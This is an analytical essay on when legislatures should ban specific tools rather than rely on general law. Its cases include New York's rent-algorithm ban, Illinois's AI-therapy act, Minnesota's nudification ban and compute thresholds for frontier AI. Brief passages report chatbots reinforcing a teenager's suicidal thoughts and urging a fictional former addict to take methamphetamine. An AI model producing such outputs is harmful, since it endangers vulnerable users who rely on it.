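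California passed a law on shared pricing algorithms in the same month that New York's governor signed the rent law. Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* calls California's restrictions broader, and they do cover every industry. They also apply to any "methodology" that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices, even without a computer. But a plaintiff still has to show that the algorithm was part of a conspiracy or that someone coerced others into adopting its prices. California did reduce what a plaintiff must allege to start such a lawsuit. New York's law covers only housing but requires a plaintiff to prove less.

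The U.S. Justice Department sued RealPage under general antitrust law in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. The settlement would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and would let the company train its models on such data only once the data were at least a year old. Tenants also sued under antitrust law, and by October 2025 landlords had agreed to pay them more than $141 million.

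The one-year limit is a definite rule about a tool, although it came from a lawsuit under a general standard. *Choosing How to Regulate*, by Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, explains when agencies can regulate through lawsuits. The industry must be concentrated enough that settling with individual firms works almost as well as a regulation, and the agency needs some leverage over those firms. In one of the paper's examples, the main makers of heavy diesel engines signed a $1 billion settlement in 1998 and accepted emission limits that the law barred the Environmental Protection Agency from imposing directly.

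New York's law is stricter than the RealPage settlement. It covers "historical or contemporaneous" prices and has no exemption for old or public data, although City Limits describes it as a ban on software that relies on private information. RealPage has sued to challenge the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025).

That lawsuit counts against Dickinson's expectation that incumbents will shape the rules meant to constrain them. The law's supporters included the American Economic Liberties Project, which argued in *Economic Liberties Applauds New York's Landmark Statewide Ban on Rent Collusion Software* (2025) that the practice raised housing costs. The law mainly benefits renters, a large and scattered group that should have lost if lobbying alone had decided the matter.

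New York passed its ban on algorithmic rent coordination three years after the news organisation ProPublica drew national attention to RealPage in October 2022, so panic doesn't explain the ban well either. By then Jersey City, Philadelphia, San Francisco and Seattle had adopted similar bans, according to Vinson & Elkins' *New York Enacts S7882 Prohibiting Algorithmic Coordination in Residential Rent-Setting*. Publicity did help, since Governor Kathy Hochul made the issue a priority in her annual address in January 2025.

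It will be hard to tell whether New York's ban lowers rents. It took effect on 15 December 2025, so by early December 2026 tenants with year-long leases had renewed under it at most once. The Justice Department announced its settlement with RealPage three weeks before the ban took effect, and changes to the company's software would affect rents in other states too. Comparing New York with those states would therefore measure only the ban's effect beyond that of the settlement. The older city bans are a better test, although researchers would still have to separate their effect from that of new construction and local demand.

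### AI in therapy

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054*, which took effect on 1 August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. This applies to unlicensed people as well as chatbots, so the act is mostly a conduct rule of the kind that has long governed medicine and law, and less of a tool ban than its publicity suggests.

The technology-specific part restricts therapists. They may use AI to schedule appointments, handle bills or keep notes, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent decisions or detect emotions. It may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves the plan.

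There is direct evidence that a profession lobbied for Illinois's ban on AI therapists. The state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-Illinois) describes the bill as its own initiative in *IL State Rep. Bob Morgan's Ban on AI Therapists Secures Bipartisan Support*. The chapter's *Protect the Future of Mental Health*, which asked members to write to legislators, warned that without the law "the integrity of our profession will be at risk". The sponsor, Bob Morgan, told the House that the bill would keep licensed providers from being "usurped by those bots" and would also protect people looking for care (Illinois House of Representatives, *Transcription Debate*, 2025).

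The Act also limits what social workers may do, which is compatible with the lobbying explanation because the limits bind all their licensed competitors too. No therapist can use a chatbot to serve ten times as many clients at a lower price. The bill history in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025) shows that a House committee removed physicians from the definition of "licensed professional", so the limits on licensed professionals do not apply to physicians by name. Lobbying could explain that change, but so could physicians having their own licensing law.

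This doesn't mean that the social workers were insincere or that the law is bad. People who spend their careers treating distressed clients may have good reasons to distrust a chatbot, and they would also lose work to one. Lobbying better explains how the bill reached the legislature than why every legislator who voted on it in April and May supported it.

Blame helps explain that. The association's appeal to its members mentioned a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after a chatbot reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Miller (2025), in *AI 'therapy' will soon be outlawed here*, welcomed the bill and quoted a news report about a chatbot that told a fictional former addict to take methamphetamine. Miller wrote a week after the bill passed, so his article could not have influenced the vote, but it shows which kind of evidence attracted attention.

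The House had information about the benefits it might be giving up. Earlier on the day of the vote, 7 April 2025, it passed a bill on insurance for mental health care. That bill's sponsor said people who could not find a therapist covered by their insurance often paid $150 to $300 a session or went without care. When the AI bill came up, nobody asked whether a chatbot might help the people who went without. Less than two weeks before, researchers at Dartmouth College had published a trial in which people who used a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the chatbot's messages, so the trial doesn't show that unsupervised products are safe, but it was relevant to a bill that would stop therapists from offering such a service even under supervision.

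The Act's coverage gives some support to the idea that legislators wanted to be seen to act. It exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", so a company may argue that the law does not cover its companion chatbot because the chatbot never claims to be a therapist. Yet a lonely teenager could confide in it as readily as in a chatbot sold as therapy. The Act applies most clearly to products advertised as therapy, which also compete most directly with social workers.

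Distrust of officials explains little here. The state's licensing department sets the penalty, up to $10,000 per violation, based on the degree of harm and the circumstances. Legislators who distrusted the department would be unlikely to give it that much discretion.

### Software that makes fake nude images

"Nudification" software turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic fake nude. In May 2026 Minnesota became the first American state to ban access to it. According to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, states had previously focused on people who create or share the images, although Texas and California had passed laws aimed at the software's operators. The European Union has also prohibited such systems through its AI Act.

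Minnesota's earlier law shows why legislators decided to ban nudification technology itself. Since 2023 the state had prohibited sharing sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent. Senator Erin Maye Quade took up the ban after meeting several of the 80 women whom one man had abused with the technology, according to Ingstad Media's *Governor Walz Signs Nudification Technology Ban into Law*. He apparently had not shared the images, so the 2023 law did not cover what he did.

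Lawmakers could have closed that gap with another conduct rule that made it illegal to create such an image at all. But people can make and keep the images at home, and most victims would never find out. The companies that supply the software have to attract customers, so investigators can find them through their advertisements, which the new law also forbids. Of the three laws, Minnesota's best fits the explanation that lawmakers ban tools because misuse is hard to observe.

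The ban exempts software that requires "substantial application of technological or artistic skill" by a human creator, according to Davis and Pampuch (2026) in *Nudification technology*. Someone who uses those skills to forge a nude in a photo editor can hurt the victim just as badly, but the ban does not cover that software. Legislators seem to have objected to how easy nudification software makes the abuse. Maye Quade spoke of predators who victimise people "with the click of a button", according to FOX 9's *Nudification becomes illegal for websites, apps in Minnesota on Aug. 1*.

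The exception also protects artists and the companies that sell editing software, so lobbying could have influenced it. A simpler explanation is that banning photo editors would prevent a great many harmless uses. The exception makes the law fit its purpose better but also makes it less definite, because a court may have to decide how much skill counts as substantial.

The bill predates the scandal that may have helped it pass. The Senate version, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119* (2025), dates from February 2025. A committee approved it that April, and the Senate then took no recorded action on it for a year. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused an international outcry by using it to undress real people in photographs. The Senate returned to the bill on 20 April, and both chambers had passed the ban by the end of the month. The legislature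 was out of session for much of the intervening year, so the scandal explains at most part of the timing.

The Minnesota Senate voted 65 to 0 for the bill and the House voted 132 to 1, according to MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026). The lone opponent, Drew Roach, argued that the bill did not address the root cause. A near-unanimous vote can mean that legislators were afraid to oppose a popular bill or that the bill was good. Few people would miss software whose main use is to humiliate others, so ignoring the software's lost benefits probably distorted this decision much less than the one in Illinois.

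A change in the bill's wording suggests that distrust of officials was not a major reason for the ban. An early version, as summarised by Minnesota House Research, set a civil penalty of "not less than" $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The final law caps the penalty at $500,000, which gives the authorities more room for judgment.

Existing law had been of some use against these companies. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under laws that included California's general ban on unfair business practices. Such lawsuits can close individual sites, but they depend on finding operators who may be anonymous or abroad. A few settlements can work as regulation for RealPage or the makers of diesel engines, but the nudification industry is too scattered for that. A state ban faces the same difficulty with foreign operators, although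 it gives prosecutors less to prove.

### Enforcement costs and mixed motives

If legislators had banned these tools to save money, one would expect some of them to mention it. They gave other reasons:

| Law | Who enforces it | Expected cost of enforcement | Main reasons that supporters gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, rent-setting software | State attorney general, under antitrust law | The Act and its sponsor's statement give no figure | Clearer law and lower rents |
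| Illinois, AI in therapy | State licensing department | No figure in the House debate; Morgan said existing enforcement would cover it | Protecting clients and licensed professionals |
| Minnesota, fake nude images | Attorney general and private lawsuits | Analysts had expected the state to spend nothing extra on a 2023 deepfake bill | Protecting women and children |

That day, the Illinois Republican who questioned Morgan about enforcement also asked the sponsors of a Medicare study and a recreation programme what their bills would cost the state, but he did not ask that about the AI bill. Morgan had told him that the licensing department already acted against people who pretended to be therapists and would treat chatbots the same way. That would add to the department's caseload, so it would be an odd argument for a law meant to relieve an overworked agency.

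In Minnesota, the ban probably moved costs to the state. The Minnesota Legislature's *Consolidated Fiscal Note* (2023), on the earlier deepfake bill, predicted some cost to local governments but none to the state. The 2026 law instead relies on the state's attorney general and on victims who sue. An early version of the 2026 law would have spent the penalties on victims' services, so the attorney general could not have counted on that money to fund more cases.

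New York's law comes closest to the easily policed rule Dickinson describes, because the attorney general no longer has to prove that landlords conspired. But even a wealthy agency would welcome that change, since a conspiracy can be hard to prove no matter how many lawyers investigate it.

Several explanations can be true of the same law. In Illinois, members of a profession wrote the bill, frightening stories made it easy to support, and nobody spoke for the people who might have wanted a cheap chatbot. In Minnesota, legislators had a good reason to target software because private abuse is hard to detect, but public anger may also have made them act faster. In New York, legislators faced a problem of proof, but some also disliked letting a machine set rents.

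Legislators seldom admit to protecting a profession or fearing bad headlines, so their public statements can't show how much each motive mattered. The changes they make to a bill are better evidence. If Minnesota's legislators had only wanted to look tough on nudification, they would have had little reason to change the minimum penalty to a maximum. New York's legislators could likewise have banned rent-setting software outright, but they chose a definition that lets landlords use software with their own data.

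## When should a law ban a tool, and how can it leave room for judgment?

A legislature can ban a tool for bad reasons and still be right to ban it. Illinois's social workers stood to gain from the limits on AI therapy, but that doesn't show whether the limits leave clients worse off. Judging a ban requires comparing it with what lawmakers could have done instead, which is mainly to leave the tool legal and enforce general law better.

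### The case for general law

A swindler once had to spend hours finding a victim and learning her weaknesses to tailor a lie to her. Dickinson points out that software now does this for many victims with almost no extra effort for each. The lies themselves are old and already illegal. On this view, the problem is a lack of enforcement, and banning A/B testing does nothing to fix it.

Dickinson would rely more on victims to enforce the law. They cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they can sue under state law, and their lawyers don't depend on the FTC's budget. Victims also know what the seller told them, so a court can judge the whole transaction, and honest companies can keep using their tools.

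Private lawsuits often fail, though, and Dickinson identifies four kinds of scheme that escape them:

- **Fly-by-nighters** hide their identity or operate from abroad. Cross-border fraud accounted for less than 1 per cent of fraud reports in 1996 and more than 10 per cent in 2023. The median victim loses between $141 and $511, which would not pay for a lawsuit overseas.
- **Nickel-and-dimers** take small sums from many people. A credit-repair company called Turbo Solutions allegedly charged $1,500 for "help" that included filing false reports of identity theft. Few lawyers would take one customer's case for a share of that.
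- **User-interface shapeshifters** show different screens to different customers and keep changing them. Customers then struggle to show that they all suffered the same wrong, which they must do to sue as a group.
- **Calculated arbitrators** make customers agree to settle disputes privately, one at a time. One study estimated that arbitration agreements cover more than 60 per cent of online sales in the United States.

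The FTC avoids most of these obstacles. Customers' arbitration agreements don't bind it, it can demand documents before it files a case, and it can exchange evidence with foreign police. Dickinson would therefore have the agency focus on these four kinds of scheme and leave the rest to private lawsuits. He would prefer legislation that gave victims who win their cases fixed damages or their legal fees, perhaps with limits on arbitration clauses, but he doesn't expect Congress to pass it.

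Dickinson's later article extends the argument to new technology in general. He argues that lawmakers should default to general law, admit how little they can foresee, let courts adapt old doctrines to real disputes, and allow innovation until somebody shows that it causes harm. He takes the point about foresight from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among millions of people and cannot be collected in one place.

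There is good reason to put the burden of proof on those who want to ban a tool, because a mistaken ban may last for decades before anyone notices the error. When lawmakers mistakenly allow a tool, they can learn from the people it harms.

Dickinson's plan falls short where it is most needed. Of the 100 largest American companies, 81 use arbitration agreements with consumers, and 78 of those also bar group lawsuits. If the same is true of online sellers generally, most buyers with small losses have to rely on the FTC, which brings a few dozen fraud cases a year. Choosing those cases more carefully would help, but it wouldn't give most victims a remedy.

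### The case for naming the technology

Paul Ohm, a law professor, defended technology-specific laws in an essay on surveillance in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). He objected to the habit of treating technology neutrality as a principle. He argued that Congress should decide case by case whether to name a technology, and that it should often do so when regulating government surveillance.

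Ohm's main concern was who decides what happens when technology changes. American law on pen registers, devices that record which numbers a telephone dials, once referred to "numbers dialed". In 2001 Congress changed this to "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which covers much more than telephones. Officials who wanted to apply the law to a new kind of network had previously needed to go back to Congress, but the new wording let them interpret it for themselves. Ohm called the effect of specific wording a "technology sunset", because the law expires when people stop using the technology, and legislators then have to reconsider the subject.

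Neutral laws can also come to cover far more than lawmakers considered. In 1994 Congress required telecommunications carriers to build networks that the police could tap. The hearings dealt almost entirely with digital telephone switches, but the statute's wording was general. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission applied it to broadband and internet calls. Libraries and universities objected that they might have to build surveillance access into their networks, but they lost in court. Ohm complained that Congress had heard very little evidence about the internet before passing a law that came to govern it.

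Dickinson tells a similar story about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from the 1980s, but as a warning against technology-specific laws. By 2021 the government was reading the Act so broadly that breaking an employer's computer policy could be a crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States*, partly because it would have made millions of people criminals. Ohm cites the same Act as an example of neutral drafting, because a federal appeals court thought its definition of "computer" covered every mobile phone and iPod.

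Both descriptions are fair. The Act names a technology, but computers spread into nearly everything, so its scope grew as a neutral law's would have. A law that names a tool stays narrow only while the tool's use is limited.

Specific laws are easier to apply, but Ohm's argument does not depend on this advantage. Even critics such as Wang and colleagues acknowledge the advantage, though they expect rules based on the technical features of AI models to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

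Ohm's case is weaker for laws that restrict companies. Legislators have good reason to make the police ask before extending their own powers, and he cites decades of wiretapping abuses to show why. A consumer agency that applies an old law to a new kind of fraud also gains some power, but not the power to listen to people's telephone calls.

Ohm also relies on general law to cover the gap when a specific statute lapses. For surveillance, this is the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. He welcomes its vagueness because government lawyers who are unsure what it allows will hesitate before they approve a new method. For companies, the laws on fraud and negligence cover the gap. Ohm and Dickinson therefore agree that a legal system needs broad standards to fall back on, but they differ over how often legislators should add specific statutes.

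Congress may never hold the review that Ohm values, as happened when the autodialler definition went out of date, or it may hold the review but do it badly. In 2007 intelligence officials asked Congress to stop treating cable calls differently from satellite calls. They said that almost all transoceanic calls had travelled by satellite when Congress wrote the law in 1978. David Kris, who later ran the Justice Department's national security division, thought this exaggerated, because undersea cables had also carried large numbers of calls. Ohm could not establish who was right, but he suspected that Congress had not tried hard enough to find out, because it put too much faith in neutrality.

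### Preventing harm or paying for it

Dickinson would mostly rely on lawsuits after harm occurs. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out four considerations for judging whether it is wise to wait. An example with invented figures makes them easier to see.

Suppose a precaution costs a firm $300,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $50 million accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It prevents an average of $500,000 of harm a year, so the firm should take it. The firm will take the precaution if it must pay for all the harm it causes.

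- **Who knows more.** Suppose the precaution costs half the firms $300,000 and the other half $900,000, and only the firms know which group they belong to. Under liability, only the low-cost firms take it, and society gains an average of $100,000 per firm. A regulator that requires it of everyone causes an average loss of $100,000.
- **Whether the wrongdoer can pay.** A firm with $20 million in assets cannot lose more than $20 million. The precaution saves it an average of only $200,000, so it does without. Any firm with less than $30 million would do the same.
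- **Whether anyone will sue.** If victims sue only half the time, the precaution saves even a rich firm only $250,000, which is less than it costs.
- **What each system costs to run.** Courts act only after an accident, while inspectors visit everybody. If one firm in 100 has an accident each year and each case costs $2 million, liability costs $20,000 per firm. Yearly inspections at $50,000 would cost more than twice as much.

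Courts can make up for harms that never lead to lawsuits by awarding higher damages, but this doesn't work against a firm with no money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models accidents in which the injurer's assets are smaller than the harm. Both individuals and firms can be in this position, even counting their insurance.

Victims are unlikely to sue in any of Dickinson's four schemes, and in many of them the swindler could not or would not pay. Under Shavell's analysis, these are the weakest cases for liability. The FTC can sue when victims don't, but it can't recover money that a swindler has spent or hidden. A tool ban wouldn't help either, because regulating people before they cause harm works only if the government can find them by then.

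For A/B testing by large companies, Shavell's considerations mostly favour liability, because the companies know far more about their experiments than the FTC does and can afford to pay for the harm they do. The case for regulation is stronger for nudification software. Its victims are often unaware of the abuse, while its suppliers have to advertise. The person who made a picture may have no money to pay damages, and a regulator needs little inside knowledge to see what the software is for.

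Shavell's analysis helps lawmakers decide when to act, but they still have to decide what to restrict. The analysis does not favour banning a particular tool over other ways of acting in advance, such as licensing a factory or limiting its chimney emissions. A tool ban makes most sense when liability would fail and the tool either has few good uses or has good uses that are easy to exempt.

### Bans that leave room for judgment

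Lawmakers who restrict a tool can still let someone decide cases where the law's wording would produce the wrong result. The usual ways of doing this all involve trade-offs.

A law can leave room for judgment by backing a list with a catch-all clause. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a clause known as the general purpose criterion, which treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The treaty also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, and countries must declare specified activities involving them and accept inspections.

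In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The treaty's general purpose criterion made it an illegal weapon anyway, but no country had been obliged to declare it. Member states then added Novichok agents to the schedules, effective June 2020. The criterion depends on intent, which inspectors cannot measure the way they measure a stock of a listed chemical, so it forbids much more than they can verify. The American law on drug analogues has a similar problem in court.

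Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein, in *Catalogs* (2015), recommend tying the catch-all clause more closely to the list. Their "catalog" names several examples with a common feature and adds words such as "and the like", so judges can extend it to similar cases. A catalog of deceptive web designs might name prechecked boxes, fees shown only on the last screen and cancellation links in the same colour as the background. A judge could then apply the ban to any other design that hides what the customer is agreeing to. Lawmakers don't have to think of every trick, and judges have less freedom than under a ban on "unfair" designs.

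Listing examples to show judges what a general category covers works only if the examples have something in common. The Armed Career Criminal Act lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, or other crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges disagreed about whether drunk driving or fleeing from the police resembled burglary in the relevant way. The Supreme Court interpreted the clause in four cases, then struck it down as too vague in *Johnson v. United States* (2015).

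A rebuttable presumption settles ordinary cases and lets people argue that theirs is different, but it works as a ban when nobody can get the evidence needed to rebut it. Since June 2022, an American law has required customs officers to presume that goods from China's Xinjiang region are the product of forced labour, and to keep them out unless the importer proves otherwise with clear and convincing evidence. Few importers can investigate a factory there freely enough to obtain such evidence. In the law's early years, most importers who got their goods released did so by showing that the goods had no connection with Xinjiang.

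Safe harbours combine a rule for people who want certainty with a standard for everyone else. American privacy rules on medical records no longer apply once a hospital has removed the information that identifies patients. The hospital can delete 18 kinds of detail, including names, telephone numbers and full dates of birth, or hire an expert to determine that the risk of identification is very small. A small clinic can follow the list, while a research hospital that needs exact dates can pay for an expert. But the list dates from 2000, and people now have far more outside data that they could match against the records to identify patients.

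A related problem is how much protection to give those who follow the rule. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that if courts err unpredictably, even careful firms risk large damages, and some will avoid activities that would have benefited society more than the firms themselves. A safety standard set in advance can reduce that risk. They argue that meeting the standard should protect a firm from liability completely in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others. The Supreme Court gave Honda complete protection in its airbag case but refused it to Mazda.

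Lawmakers can also ban something and let an agency grant waivers. When the Federal Aviation Administration wrote rules for small commercial drones in 2016, it prohibited night flights unless the operator showed that the flight would be safe. Most of the early waivers were for night flying. In 2021 the agency began letting pilots fly at night without a waiver if they took updated training and fitted an anti-collision light. It had learned from the applications which restriction it could relax, much as Kotowski and colleagues' regulator learns by watching firms. Until then, operators who wanted to fly at night had to apply and wait. Dickinson objects that such systems delay newcomers and protect established firms, which can handle the paperwork more easily.

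An expiry date forces legislators to vote again if they want to keep a law. Congress set its 2007 surveillance law to expire after six months because it was concerned that it had acted in a rush. In 2008 it passed a replacement that, in Ohm's account, used different wording, "albeit to the same ends". The officials who use a power will always be there to argue for renewing it. The debate over renewing a tool ban may be even more one-sided, because the companies that would have argued against renewal may never have been founded.

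Finally, lawmakers can delegate the job of updating the law. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Member countries can speed up the timetable for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Manufacturers replaced many of the listed chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Because hydrofluorocarbons weren't on the list, restricting them required an amendment, which the countries did not agree to until 2016.

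### Computing thresholds for frontier AI

Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, combine several of these methods. The European Union and California both use a numerical threshold to decide which models the law covers, and impose broader duties on the developers of those models.

The European and Californian thresholds refer to the amount of computation used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments the model learns from). Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

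| | EU AI Act | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Training computation** | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| **Adjustments to coverage** | Developers can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk; the Commission can designate models below it | The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
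| **Main duties** | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| **Who can change the number** | The Commission | The legislature, on a state agency's advice |

The European duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Californian law took effect in January 2026. The European threshold is a rebuttable presumption that can be updated under delegated powers, while California's is a plain rule.

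Like Wang and colleagues, Sara Hooker doubts that computation is a good measure of danger. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. DeepSeek's V3 model competed with leading American models while using a third of the computation that triggers the European presumption. It used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

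Better methods also make a fixed computation threshold go out of date. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The threshold will then miss models with dangerous abilities, while also covering unremarkable models that use more computation because hardware has become cheaper.

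The alternatives also have problems. Schuett proposed that AI laws should name the causes of particular risks, such as a technical approach, an application or a capability. A law on face recognition can name the application, but a general-purpose model has no single application. Capability seems closer to what matters, yet Wang and colleagues note that scores on capability tests are often a poor guide to how a model performs real tasks. Nobody can run those tests until the model is at least partly trained, whereas a developer can estimate computation before training starts. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), therefore defended computation as a first filter to help regulators decide where to look more closely.

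A law can use a cruder filter when it imposes less on the developers whose models it catches. A developer wrongly caught by a ban loses the model, while one wrongly caught by these laws has to run extra tests and write reports, so *B*, the loss from covering a harmless case, is much smaller. This may help explain why Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024 but signed the present law a year later. He rejected the earlier bill partly because smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The present law uses the same figure of 10²⁶ but mainly requires developers to publish and report.

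The duties are mostly standards, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains why they might begin that way. An example of a principle is that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a rule would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a set protocol. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles and moving towards rules over time. Its reasons are that the risks are changing fast, many safety practices are new, and developers are better placed than regulators to improve them.

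Schuett and colleagues argue that because developers' incentives differ from the public's, regulators and outside parties would have to watch closely how companies apply the principles. Governments would also urgently have to build up expertise. The plan assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start.

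Kaplow's cost model also supports using a standard for now. Only a few companies train models of this size, and a detailed rule might be obsolete within a year, so the research needed to write it would benefit few firms. Rules become more worthwhile as more firms cross the threshold and safety practices settle.

Shavell's considerations favour different approaches. Developers know the most about their own models, which favours leaving the method to them. But they may be unable to pay for the worst outcomes. California's law addresses catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and a developer with $500 million in revenue could easily owe more than it has. Imposing duties in advance while leaving their content open takes account of both.

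The weakness of this design is that someone still has to decide what the law requires in practice. California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and can penalise it for breaking its own promises. The state does not decide how strict those promises must be, so a cautious company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. The EU goes further with its code of practice, published in July 2025, which describes measures developers can adopt to show that they comply. The code is something like a safe harbour and a first step from principles towards rules.

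### Software that applies standards

If software could give legal advice and examine cases cheaply, standards would lose much of their extra cost, and lawmakers would have less reason to accept a crude rule. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted this in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). A legislature would state its aim, and software would turn it into what they called a "microdirective", an instruction for one person at one moment. A driver in Montana would see a speed limit on her dashboard based on the road, the weather and her experience, so she would know exactly what the law required.

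Suppose that, in the earlier telemarketing example, software cut each firm's extra cost of advice from $10,000 to $1,000 and the extra cost of a case from $100,000 to $20,000. The standard would then add only $2,000 per firm, and a $2 million rule would break even at 1,000 firms instead of about 133. But software can also do the research behind a rule. If that cut the rule's cost to $200,000, the break-even point would fall to 100 firms. Software therefore favors standards only if it cuts the cost of applying the law by a larger percentage than it cuts the cost of writing it.

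In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) wanted AI systems to learn legal standards to guide their own behavior. Nobody can write an "if-then" rule for every situation an AI system will meet, just as the parties to a contract cannot foresee everything that might happen. Standards help people handle unforeseen situations, and Nay hoped they could do the same for AI.

Researchers have since tested how well AI models apply standards. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), Yonathan Arbel used more than 10,000 simulated judgments to compare models with people on questions about what is reasonable. Some models reproduced the patterns in people's answers. In negligence cases, for example, they gave more weight to social cues than to costs and benefits, as people do, contrary to the textbook approach. Jonathan Choi's results in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) were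 less encouraging. He found that models' answers about the ordinary meaning of legal terms changed with the wording of the question and the choice of model.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran used AI models to repeat experiments that other researchers had run on American federal judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. The judges had responded to how sympathetic the defendant seemed and paid little attention to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they asked GPT-5 which state's law governed a car accident, sometimes under a rule and sometimes under a standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while the judges had done so 52 per cent of the time.

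That score is remarkable, but the experiment could produce a score only because even the standard had a correct answer in the test cases. Many disputes about what is "unfair" or "reasonable" have no agreed answer, and a judge who departs from the obvious one may be using the discretion the standard was meant to give. Choi tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are now old models, and newer ones may well be steadier.

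Even very good software would leave a firm uncertain if a court could disagree with it. The government could solve this by publishing an official system and promising to accept its answers. The standard would then be an extremely detailed rule by Kaplow's definition, because anyone could find out what it required before acting. But swindlers could submit thousands of versions of a web page until one passed, so designing around the law would take minutes. To stop them, courts would need the power to punish anyone whose page passed the test but still deceived people, and honest firms would then lose some of the certainty the official system gave them.
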